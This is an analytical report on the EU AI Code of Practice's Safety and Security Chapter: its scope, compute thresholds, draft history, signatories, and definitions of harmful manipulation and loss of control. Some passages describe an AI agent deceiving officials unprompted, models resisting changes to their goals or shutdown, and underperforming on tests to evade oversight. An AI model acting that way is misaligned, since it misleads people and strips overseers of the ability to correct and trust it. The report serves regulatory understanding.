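# Harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

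## What the Code is and whom it concerns

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help them comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. One of its three parts, the Safety and Security Chapter (the Chapter), concerns only the most advanced models, and a company that signs it commits to assessing four named risks for each of them. Two of these risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, concern a model's conduct, specifically what it does to people's beliefs and choices and whether people can still steer or stop it. Such conduct is hard to define and test, so the exact words of the Chapter and the legal terms behind them matter a good deal.

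### Which models and which companies

The Act distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. A chatbot, including its interface and filters, is a system built around a trained model, which other firms may license and build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different downstream products. A model that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release falls outside the definition.

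The Act contains no measure of "significant generality", so the Commission issued guidelines in July 2025 with a working test. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law-firm blog post, a model normally qualifies if its training took at least 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. (A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is the usual measure of training computation.) The test is only indicative, so a smaller model may still qualify, and a larger one may not if it was built for a single task such as weather modelling.

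The duties fall on the provider, which Article 3(3) defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, for payment or free of charge. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* notes that the duties apply to providers both inside and outside the Union. A company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

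Article 51 sets apart a smaller class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models", so the threshold changes whenever a stronger model appears.

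Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure in the Commission's working test. Providers can contest this presumption. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above this threshold. Under recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

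The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the Chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. They thought the 10^25 threshold was sensible when the Act passed, since only a handful of models exceeded it, but they cited estimates that hundreds would do so within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise or supplement the threshold, create a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, and declare that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

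In the consolidated text of July 2026, the threshold is still 10^25. Hundreds of models may come from fewer providers, since one company may release many. Still, a smaller developer whose model crosses the threshold must work with definitions written with the largest developers in mind. Small and medium-sized enterprises may give less detail in their reports to the Commission, but the definitions are the same for all providers.

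### When a risk counts as systemic

Under Article 3(2), a risk is the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Article 3(65) adds the conditions that make a risk systemic, and Appendix 1.2 of the Chapter sets them out as three essential characteristics:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the Union market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
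- The impact can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on the model and the people who end up using their products.

The condition on capabilities excludes the most risks. On its natural reading, a harm that older, weaker models could cause just as easily is not a systemic risk, however unpleasant it may be. Mass-produced spam, for example, would not qualify if a model several generations old can write it equally well. The chairs felt they had to ask the Commission to confirm a similar reading, which suggests that they did not regard the point as settled.

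Foreseeable effects on fundamental rights or society are enough to meet the condition of impact on the Union market. Manipulation can therefore count as a systemic risk before it has harmed an election.

Appendix 1.2 also lists six contributing characteristics that help a provider judge whether a risk is systemic, though none is required. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the model's reach, can materialise quickly, can set off other risks, can cause damage that is hard to undo, or can let a few actors cause disproportionate harm. The link to capabilities and reach comes from the Act itself, in the passage that the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* reproduces.

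### The statutory duty and the legal status of the Code

Article 55 places four duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. They must also "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*).

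The article does not list the risks, give a method for assessing them or set a level at which a risk becomes acceptable. CSET remarked that it was unclear what the duty meant in practice. Codes of practice under Article 56 exist to fill that gap. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, describes the Code as detailing how providers are to implement the Act's obligations on general-purpose models.

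Article 55(2) allows a provider to rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard (a technical standard that a European standardisation body adopts at the Commission's request) is available. Only the harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity. Commentary on the Code often blurs this distinction. CSET, for instance, wrote that signatories would enjoy such a presumption, which the wording of the article does not support. The Code's statement of objectives says that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could in principle find that a signatory that had followed every measure still fell short of Article 55. According to CSET, signing does offer providers less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance another way.

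A provider that does not sign the Code still has the full statutory duty. It has to work out its own "alternative adequate means of compliance" and demonstrate them to the Commission. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, so this applies to it. CSET expected the Code to matter even for non-signatories, as an indication of the depth and rigour that the Commission would look for in any provider's risk assessment. This prediction about how officials will behave seems right, but it is not a rule of law.

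The Union amended Article 56 in July 2026. Under the new sixth paragraph, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its assessment of the code's adequacy (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In doing so, it must take the utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, where the member states sit. The amended paragraph does not include a further step mentioned in older commentary, in which the Commission would adopt the Code by an implementing act.

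### When the duties apply

The duties in Article 55 took effect on 2 August 2025 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*), but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance vendor. The supervisor is the AI Office, a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency. Under Article 3(47), every reference to the AI Office in the Act is a reference to the Commission.

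The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) points to a special rule in Article 111(3), which gives providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. Models first released after that August get no such grace period. The chairs' July 2025 statement named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, so the rule covers all three.

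*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not move any of these dates. It appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July and entered into force three days later. Its most discussed change postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern sensitive uses, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Article 113(b), which sets the 2025 date for general-purpose models, or the special rule for older models.

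### The three chapters and their authors

The Code has a Transparency chapter, a Copyright chapter and the Safety and Security Chapter. The law firm AKD notes in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* that different authors wrote each one. The Transparency and Copyright chapters concern every provider of a general-purpose model, because they deal with the general duties in Article 53. Only providers subject to Article 55 need the Safety and Security Chapter.

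The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Their working groups took comments from providers, civil society and other specialists over nine months. One group handled transparency and copyright, and three others wrote the Safety and Security Chapter. The title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists the chairs of those three groups as Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, and the vice-chairs as Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl, Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung.

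### Capabilities, propensities and affordances

Three terms recur throughout the Chapter, and both definitions that concern conduct depend on them. Appendix 1.3 treats all three as possible sources of systemic risk.

A capability is something a model can do, such as persuade people. Testers have to draw capabilities out, since a model may perform poorly only because they asked badly. The Chapter's glossary calls the technical work of bringing out a model's full range of capabilities "model elicitation".

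A propensity is something a model tends to do. One example from the Chapter's list is harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals. A model may be able to deceive its users but rarely do so, or it may have a strong tendency to mislead them but little skill at it. Testing a model's capabilities therefore gives weak evidence about its propensities, and vice versa.

An affordance is something that the model's configuration or surroundings make possible, such as access to a tool that sends e-mail. Affordances can change even if the model does not. This is why signatories also recognise, in the Chapter's recitals, that a model assessment should consider the software into which others may foreseeably integrate the model, even though the Chapter does not regulate AI systems.

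### The four specified risks

Signatories identify systemic risks in two ways. They compile their own list, working from five broad types (risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole), and they add the four risks in Appendix 1.4 whatever that exercise has produced. The Chapter calls these four the specified systemic risks, and the core of each entry is short:

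- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** risks from enabling attacks or accidents of these kinds.
- **Loss of control:** risks that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks".
- **Harmful manipulation:** risks from "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", where the target is a large population or a high-stakes decision-maker.

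The entry on loss of control defines the risk by what people can no longer do, while the other entries all define theirs by what a model enables.

A signatory agrees in advance to identify and analyse all four risks on this list, so it can argue only about how large each risk is and whether it is acceptable. A provider that has not signed the Code could still try to persuade the Commission, using the definition in Article 3(65), that a risk such as manipulation is not specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and is therefore not a systemic risk.

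Where the Act defines a term, that definition prevails over any competing reading of the Chapter. Where the wording of Appendix 1 is in doubt, signatories are to interpret it in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). A signatory unsure whether a borderline case of persuasion counts as harmful manipulation therefore has to consider the Act's conditions, which are whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, how much impact it would have, and whether it could spread.

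## How the four risks were chosen and which providers accepted them

The AI Act leaves the list of systemic risks open, so the chairs who drafted the Chapter had to draw one up. In three drafts published between November 2024 and March 2025, they cut the number of risks that every signatory had to assess from six to five and then to four. The final text of July 2025 kept the number at four. Automated AI research became part of loss of control, and discrimination moved to a wider list of risks that signatories have to consider but may set aside.

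| Risk | First draft (November 2024) | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Chapter (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Cyber offence | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry |
| Loss of control | Own entry | Own entry, as "loss of human oversight" | Own entry | Own entry |
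| Manipulation | Own entry, as "persuasion and manipulation" | Own entry, as "large-scale, harmful manipulation" | Own entry, as "harmful manipulation" | Own entry, as "harmful manipulation" |
| Automated AI research | Own entry | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Discrimination | Own entry | Own entry, limited to illegal discrimination | Example on the wider list | Example on the wider list |

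### From six risks to four

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed signatories to treating all six risks in the table as systemic. They could also add others, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance.

The chairs drew up this list of six entries, largely as a proposal for discussion, before they had decided how to choose the risks. They asked respondents what makes a risk systemic, which risks should have priority for the main list, and how to deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery.

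According to the European Commission's notice *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the second draft came out on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. About 1,000 stakeholders, including representatives of the member states, took part in the working groups and workshops.

Automated AI research was the first entry removed from the list. The chairs had originally included it because it could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable new models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) made it an example under loss of human oversight. In that draft, the chairs also clarified that model capabilities are not risks in themselves. This may explain the merger, since the ability to do AI research is a capability and the harm comes from what it leads to.

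The final text now lists autonomously creating or improving AI models as one way loss of control may emerge, and it includes the capability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk in Appendix 1.3. A signatory whose model does much of its research has to consider this when assessing loss of control. As the entry is worded, however, faster research alone is not a specified risk if people can still reliably direct, modify and shut down the model.

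Discrimination stayed on the list one draft longer. In December 2024 the chairs limited the entry to large-scale illegal discrimination that comes from a model's own propensities, excluding deliberate misuse. Their examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of illegal discriminatory patterns to many downstream applications. They also added a note to protect lawful expression, the arts and the sciences.

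The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists non-discrimination only as an example in an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", next to privacy and freedom of expression. Both the draft and the final Chapter keep discriminatory bias on the list of model propensities that can give rise to a systemic risk. Signatories therefore no longer have to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, though it still appears as a possible risk and as a possible cause of other risks.

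### The selection criteria

The chairs answered their own open questions in the second draft, where they set out the considerations behind the list. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as whether a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned the nature of the harm, such as how quickly it can materialise and whether anyone can reverse it. Both groups survive in Appendix 1.2 of the final Chapter. The chairs also used three practical criteria, which do not:

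- **Coverage:** major international frameworks sufficiently recognise the risk. The chairs named the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, the interim international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, the interim report of the United Nations advisory body on AI, and a paper by the OECD on future AI risks.
- **Assessability:** providers can meaningfully assess the risk at the level of the model, with methods that exist or that someone can reasonably develop.
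- **Established practice:** existing work by providers, scientists or others has shown that aspects of the risk can be assessed.

The chairs considered whether providers could assess a risk when deciding whether to list it. They accepted that a provider may in some cases be able to assess a risk but not mitigate it, and they did not treat this as a reason to leave the risk off the list. This matters for manipulation, because a provider may be able to measure how persuasive its model is but have little influence over how another firm uses that persuasiveness.

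The criteria of coverage and established practice both favour risks that people already study. This is useful because a commitment to assess something nobody can measure would be close to meaningless. But the list also partly reflects what researchers and companies had worked on by 2024. Even a serious risk would have had trouble meeting either criterion if it was new or neglected.

In the third draft, the chairs removed the practical criteria because these might change over time and depend on a signatory's circumstances. The removal seems to favour a broader assessment. A signatory considering a risk outside the four can no longer cite a criterion in the Code to argue that the risk does not count because no established practice exists. The final Chapter's recital on the precautionary principle also seems to favour breadth, since under it signatories should extrapolate from current trends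 in adoption and research where data do not yet permit a complete assessment.

The chairs said they had used these criteria to identify the risks in the second draft, which included discrimination, so the criteria do not explain why they later removed it. In March 2025, they gave more weight to a condition from Article 3(65), writing that they had sharpened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities.

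That condition fits discrimination poorly, since an old and fairly weak model can discriminate on a large scale if enough employers or banks use it. Weak models can also produce propaganda, so the chairs tied the manipulation entry to advanced capabilities. The second draft referred to autonomy and persuasion, and the third to manipulation over several turns of conversation. The chairs could perhaps have narrowed the discrimination entry in a similar way, but it described a flaw in models rather than an ability that grows as models improve.

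The AI Office separately questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. In a box in the second draft, it said that systemic risk is a fundamental notion of the Act and must mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign. It therefore suggested that some of the criteria and the lists of risks "might ultimately be better placed" in its own guidelines. The list stayed in the Code, so only signatories have committed to addressing these four risks specifically.

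### What recital 110 contributes

According to the opening of Appendix 1.4, the drafters took into account recital 110 of the Act and international approaches under Article 56(1). A recital helps to interpret a law but imposes no duties of its own. Recital 110 gives examples of systemic risks, then lists matters that the legislators say international approaches have drawn attention to. It supports some of the four risks more strongly than others.

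The Chapter's wording is closest to the recital's on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The recital names these risks and mentions lower barriers to entry for developing, designing, acquiring or using weapons. It also names offensive cyber capabilities, with vulnerability discovery, exploitation and operational use as examples. The chairs used the first two examples in their first draft and added operational use in the third.

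Loss of control draws on two passages in the recital. One concerns unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent, meaning whether a model does what people want. The other concerns models that copy themselves or train other models. These passages account for much of the Chapter's entry, including misalignment, self-replication and the autonomous creation of AI models. They also provide some basis in the legislation for merging automated AI research into loss of control, although the recital does not combine the two subjects.

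The recital does not name manipulation. Its closest passages concern negative effects on democratic processes and the facilitation of disinformation, with threats to democratic values and human rights. The first draft stayed close to this language, covering large-scale disinformation and risks to "democratic values and human rights". Later drafts moved further from the recital by shifting the focus from false content towards the distortion of people's behaviour. A provider that wanted to argue that the drafters had invented one of the four risks would have its strongest case with manipulation, but it would still have to address the reference to fundamental rights and society in Article 3(65).

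Recital 110 does mention harmful bias and discrimination, with risks to individuals, communities or societies. It therefore supports an entry the chairs dropped more directly than one they kept. The chairs may still have chosen correctly, because a risk must also meet the binding definition in Article 3(65), but recital 110 alone cannot justify a list of exactly these four risks.

Other matters in the recital appear elsewhere in the Chapter. Chain reactions are among the contributing characteristics in Appendix 1.2, and the control of physical systems is among the capabilities in Appendix 1.3. Interference with critical infrastructure falls partly under the cyber offence entry and partly under the wider list in Appendix 1.1.

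### The dispute over the wider list

Rights organisations criticised the third draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit that took part in three of the four working groups, submitted comments to the AI Office. CAIDP (2025) said the draft requirements "move further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act" and from the protection of fundamental rights. In March 2025 the human-rights organisation WITNESS objected that changes to transparency, risk assessment and copyright undermined fundamental rights (WITNESS, *EU AI Act*, 2025). Both objections went beyond the list of risks. CAIDP, for example, also complained that providers would have to disclose too little information.

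It is not entirely clear how far the third draft made the rights-related risks optional, although their heading, "for potential consideration", suggests that they were. Under Measure II.3.1, signatories "shall additionally select" any other systemic risk that their model would foreseeably pose, provided that it is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But in their note on the appendix, the chairs wrote that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate" additional risks "in the future". A company that read the note could reasonably conclude that the whole wider list was voluntary.

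The chairs explained in the draft that they had left some risks they considered serious off the compulsory list because other law addressed them better. They pointed to the AI Act's chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation, the Digital Services Act (which regulates online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (which regulates the largest of them). They also wanted to avoid locking in an inappropriate set of risks while so much was uncertain.

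There are good reasons for this division of labour. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends heavily on how an employer uses it, and the employer or the maker of the recruitment software is often better placed than the model's provider to find out. The argument is weaker where a fault in one model reaches thousands of products. In her response to the third draft, Gaia Marcus, director of the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards in addition to certifying each vehicle (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). She was defending the Code's purpose in general, but the comparison also applies to discrimination, since a firm that builds on a biased model may be unable to correct the bias.

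The chairs' argument is now somewhat weaker. They relied partly on the Act's rules for AI systems, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed those for high-risk systems. Data-protection law and the rules for platforms still apply, but part of the protection that was supposed to make a compulsory entry unnecessary is not yet in force.

### What the final text conceded

The final Chapter covers four compulsory risks and a list of risks that signatories compile themselves. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories base this list on the types of risk in Appendix 1.1. Under Measure 2.1, they examine the nature and possible sources of each listed risk and identify which are systemic.

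The most important change from March is that signatories "will draw upon" the example risks in Appendix 1.1 when they compile their list. In March, the examples were only "for potential consideration". In the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the Chapter, they include non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes, the environment, and illegal, hateful or false content. Public mental health and the concentration of power are new. The chairs also added capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of systemic risk, and made disregard for fundamental rights an example of misalignment with human values.

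Signatories must also consider outside information, including lessons from serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts. If the AI Office had recently published evidence about discrimination, for example, a signatory would find it difficult to leave that risk off its list without explanation.

Critics did not get discrimination restored to the list of compulsory risks. A signatory can set discrimination aside after considering it and concluding that it is not specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, but it cannot set aside manipulation or loss of control in this way. To decide what is acceptable, a signatory must define measurable risk tiers for each of the four specified risks, but it may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers are unsuitable.

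The wider list is useful in borderline cases of harmful manipulation. A chatbot might harm the mental health of many isolated users without strategically distorting their beliefs. This may fall outside the specified risk, but the signatory still has to consider it because Appendix 1.1 lists public mental health as an example. The same applies to a model that spreads false content only because it is unreliable.

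In their July 2025 statement, the chairs described difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but they also thought the Chapter was the best framework of its kind in the world.

### Who signed and who refused

A day after the Code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign it and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* (2025). CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called the Code's demands disproportionate. Its objection was to the Code in general, and Agence Europe did not report a separate complaint about manipulation or loss of control.

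In its invitation to providers, the European Commission (2025) offered a practical reason to sign by saying that, for signatories, it would focus its enforcement on whether they adhered to the Code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines. He added that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

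The Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect. Kroet (2025) reported in Euronews that it included about 26 companies, among them Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic was also an early signatory.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. TechInformed reported that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". On that account, its complaint did not extend to the part of the Code that contains the four risks. xAI has the same commitments on manipulation and loss of control as a company that signed everything, but it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

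Meta refused all three chapters. According to TechInformed's summary, Meta thought the Code was too restrictive and set Europe "down the wrong path". This objection is too broad to show whether Meta objects to the two definitions or only to the burden of the Code as a whole, so its refusal is poor evidence that the definitions are unworkable.

A signature is equally weak evidence that a provider agreed with the definitions. Companies could sign the whole Code or, as xAI did, only one chapter, but they could not choose among the specified risks. A provider that found the entry on manipulation vague but the rest of the Chapter sensible might well have signed anyway, especially given the promise of more predictable enforcement.

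By September 2026 the official list was shorter than the one that Kroet had reported. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that it updates as it confirms signatures, then named 21 full signatories:

- **Based in the United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- **Based elsewhere:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI, Open Hippo and Pleias.

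The page listed xAI separately, for the Safety and Security Chapter only, and still did not list Meta. The Commission gave no reason on the page for the drop in numbers.

The number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely the two definitions apply in practice, because a company can sign the whole Code without having a model that falls under the systemic-risk duties. Such a company has nothing to assess under the Chapter until it develops one. It is more informative that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all accepted the Chapter, since they made the four models that CSET gave as examples above the Act's computing threshold in 2025. Signatories have also set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they can discuss how to apply the Chapter.

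TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the September 2026 list either. If any of them places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it will, like Meta, be bound by the Act but not by the Chapter's definitions of manipulation and loss of control.

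## What the definition of harmful manipulation covers

The three-sentence entry on harmful manipulation in Appendix 1.4 covers the risk of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers and work through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Of these terms, the Chapter's glossary, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, defines only deception. For the rest, a signatory has to rely on ordinary meaning, the Act's definition of systemic risk and, with some caution, the earlier drafts.

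### What each phrase covers

The word "enabling", which also appears in the entries on weapons and cyber-attacks, refers to what a model would let someone do, so the risk can exist before anyone has been manipulated. The entry does not limit who that someone is, so it would cover an AI company that used its own model to sway legislators as well as a customer who did so. The glossary supports this reading because it defines the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors".

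The model has to make a substantial difference, since the risk includes "significantly enhancing capabilities for persuasion, deception, and personalised targeting". The definition does not specify whose capabilities, but a parallel phrase in the weapons and cyber entries refers to malicious actors, which suggests that it means the people who use the model. It also sets no baseline for measuring the enhancement. Because a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, the comparison should probably be with what the same people could do using older or weaker models, as well as with what they could do without a model.

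Under the glossary, "including" and its grammatical variations, such as "includes" in this entry, introduce a non-exhaustive set that is "the minimum required by the term referred to". A signatory must therefore consider every item that follows the word, but cannot treat the list as complete. For example, an assessment that ignored long conversations would be incomplete, because the entry mentions them. But a signatory could not dismiss a campaign of single messages just because no conversation took place.

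"Strategic distortion" is the most important and least clear part of the entry. "Distortion" implies that a belief or choice has moved away from some baseline, which could be what the person would otherwise have thought or what they would have thought on a fair view of the evidence. A good teacher changes what pupils believe without distorting it, which fits only the second baseline. "Strategic" implies a purpose, so a model that gets a date wrong by mistake does not meet the definition, however many people read the error.

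The definition covers distortion of either behaviour or beliefs. A campaign that convinces millions of people that officials rigged an election has distorted their beliefs, even if none of them ever votes differently.

The Code gives no figure for "large populations" and no list of "high-stakes decision-makers", though in ordinary usage these decision-makers would include ministers, judges, central bankers and military commanders. Targeting one of them may be enough, since a single minister's decision can affect a whole country and so meet the Act's condition that the impact spreads at scale. A swindler who uses a chatbot to empty one pensioner's bank account targets neither group. If he runs the same fraud against several hundred thousand pensioners, he is probably targeting a large population, even though each conversation is separate. Otherwise the definition would make little sense, because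 personalised targeting always reaches people one at a time.

The entry "particularly" mentions multi-turn interactions, in which a model replies several times and can adjust its approach to a person's answers, and cases in which people are unaware of the influence or cannot reasonably detect it. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, which concerns the Article 5 ban, similarly describes techniques that people are not consciously aware of. Cohen (2023), in an article on the proposed AI Act, treated hidden influence as one of two defining features of manipulation. The Chapter only gives hidden influence special attention, so visible influence may also count.

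The entry ends with "exploitation based on protected characteristics", such as religion or disability. Exploitation is neither a right nor a democratic process, so the phrase presumably describes one way of undermining them. Cohen's other defining feature, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, is broader, because loneliness or debt can make someone easy to manipulate without being a protected characteristic. A model that exploits lonely people may still meet the core definition, but a signatory could more easily overlook it.

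### How the wording changed

The chairs rewrote this entry in every draft, and the changes were larger than the nearly constant heading suggests.

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conduct** | Large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation or misinformation | Large-scale manipulation | "Targeted distortion" of behaviour | "Strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs |
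| **Harm** | Risks to democratic values and human rights | Risks to fundamental rights or democratic values | Significant harm on a large scale, actual or reasonably likely | No separate threshold; the capabilities "could undermine" democratic processes and fundamental rights |
| **Examples** | Election interference, loss of trust in the media, homogenised or oversimplified knowledge | Large-scale election interference, coordinated manipulation campaigns | Manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, large-scale fraud, exploitation based on protected characteristics | Enhanced persuasion, deception and personalised targeting; exploitation based on protected characteristics |

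The European Commission's first draft was the broadest, and the chairs clearly had more in mind at that stage than covert propaganda. The draft included the homogenisation of knowledge, which might happen without anyone intending it because many people get their answers from the same few models. A separate passage on the nature of systemic risks listed both intentional and unintentional risks, and both open and hidden ones.

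The European Commission's second draft removed "persuasion" from the heading and added "harmful". It also cut disinformation, misinformation, distrust of the media and homogenised knowledge from the entry. It kept election interference and added an example about coordinated and sophisticated campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour. The chairs' note on the changes does not explain them, so the following reasons are inferences. The chairs may have wanted to exclude ordinary advertising and political campaigning. They may also have cut effects such as homogenised knowledge because these are hard to attribute to the most advanced capabilities in particular.

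The European Commission's third draft borrowed heavily from the Article 5 ban. The distortion had to cause people to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", and significant harm had to be at least reasonably likely. This test was demanding, but the chairs attached a guide with a much lower bar. Under the guide, the risk existed unless one could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that the model enabled an AI system to use the manipulative or deceptive techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices. The intention of the system's provider or deployer did not matter. Almost any capable language model can deceive people in some product, so every model that the Chapter concerns would probably have met the guide's test for the risk.

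That draft no longer gave election interference as an example, and it mentioned democratic processes only in the optional list of other risks. The published summary of changes says the descriptions were "refined and expanded" but gives no specifics about manipulation.

The final text dropped the guide, the test of whether a person's decision had changed, and the threshold of significant harm. It added beliefs, persuasion, personalised targeting and influence that people cannot detect, and it moved high-stakes decision-makers from the examples into the core definition. It also restored the reference to democratic processes, but not the one to election interference. The Chapter contains no explanation of these changes. One plausible reason is that a provider testing a model before release cannot show that a particular person would otherwise have decided differently. Another is that Article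 5 concerns AI systems, while the Chapter concerns models.

Large-scale fraud is no longer a compulsory item, but a fraud that deceives a large population still fits the core wording. The explicit threshold of significant harm has gone, but the word "harmful" remains in the heading, and Article 3(65) still requires a significant impact on the Union market. The final entry therefore counts more as distortion than the third draft's did, though the required severity of the consequences may not be much lower.

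### Whose strategy counts

"Enabling" most naturally means that a person has a strategy and the model helps carry it out, as when a government uses a model to run thousands of false online personas. If this were the only reading, a signatory could focus on misuse and ignore what its model does unprompted.

The definition does not specify who must devise the strategy. Suppose a company tells an AI agent (a model that can take actions as well as answer questions) to get a merger approved, and the agent decides to mislead the officials reviewing it. The company did not ask for deception, so the strategy is the model's own in the sense that matters for risk. It targets high-stakes decision-makers and uses deception, one of the listed means. It would be odd to exclude this case because no human devised the strategy.

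The rest of the Chapter supports the wider reading. The sources of systemic risk listed in Appendix 1.3 include both the capability to manipulate and the tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive". The recital on interpretation calls for a purposive reading focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risks.

The third draft expressly included models' propensity to manipulate, but the final entry refers only to capabilities. A signatory might therefore argue that the chairs had narrowed the risk to human misuse. This argument seems weak, because the propensity remains in Appendix 1.3 and the chairs never said they meant to exclude it. It is safer to examine both capabilities and propensity.

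### Deception by a model or by its user

The glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others". The definition also covers behaviours for evading oversight, such as deliberately performing badly when the model detects that it is being tested. Under the Chapter's rules, this definition applies wherever the word appears, including in the entry on manipulation.

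The definition can cover propaganda that a model writes on request, such as a thousand false news stories ordered by a campaigner, even though one would normally call the campaigner the deceiver. It does not require the model to intend anything or to know that a story is false. The behaviour qualifies if the model's output reliably leaves readers with false beliefs, whoever asked for it.

The definition is harder to apply when, for example, a campaigner writes the lie himself and uses the model only to decide who should receive it. The false belief then comes from the campaigner's text, so it is doubtful that the model's choice of recipients is deceptive behaviour. This hardly matters in practice, because the entry also covers personalised targeting and any one of the three means is enough.

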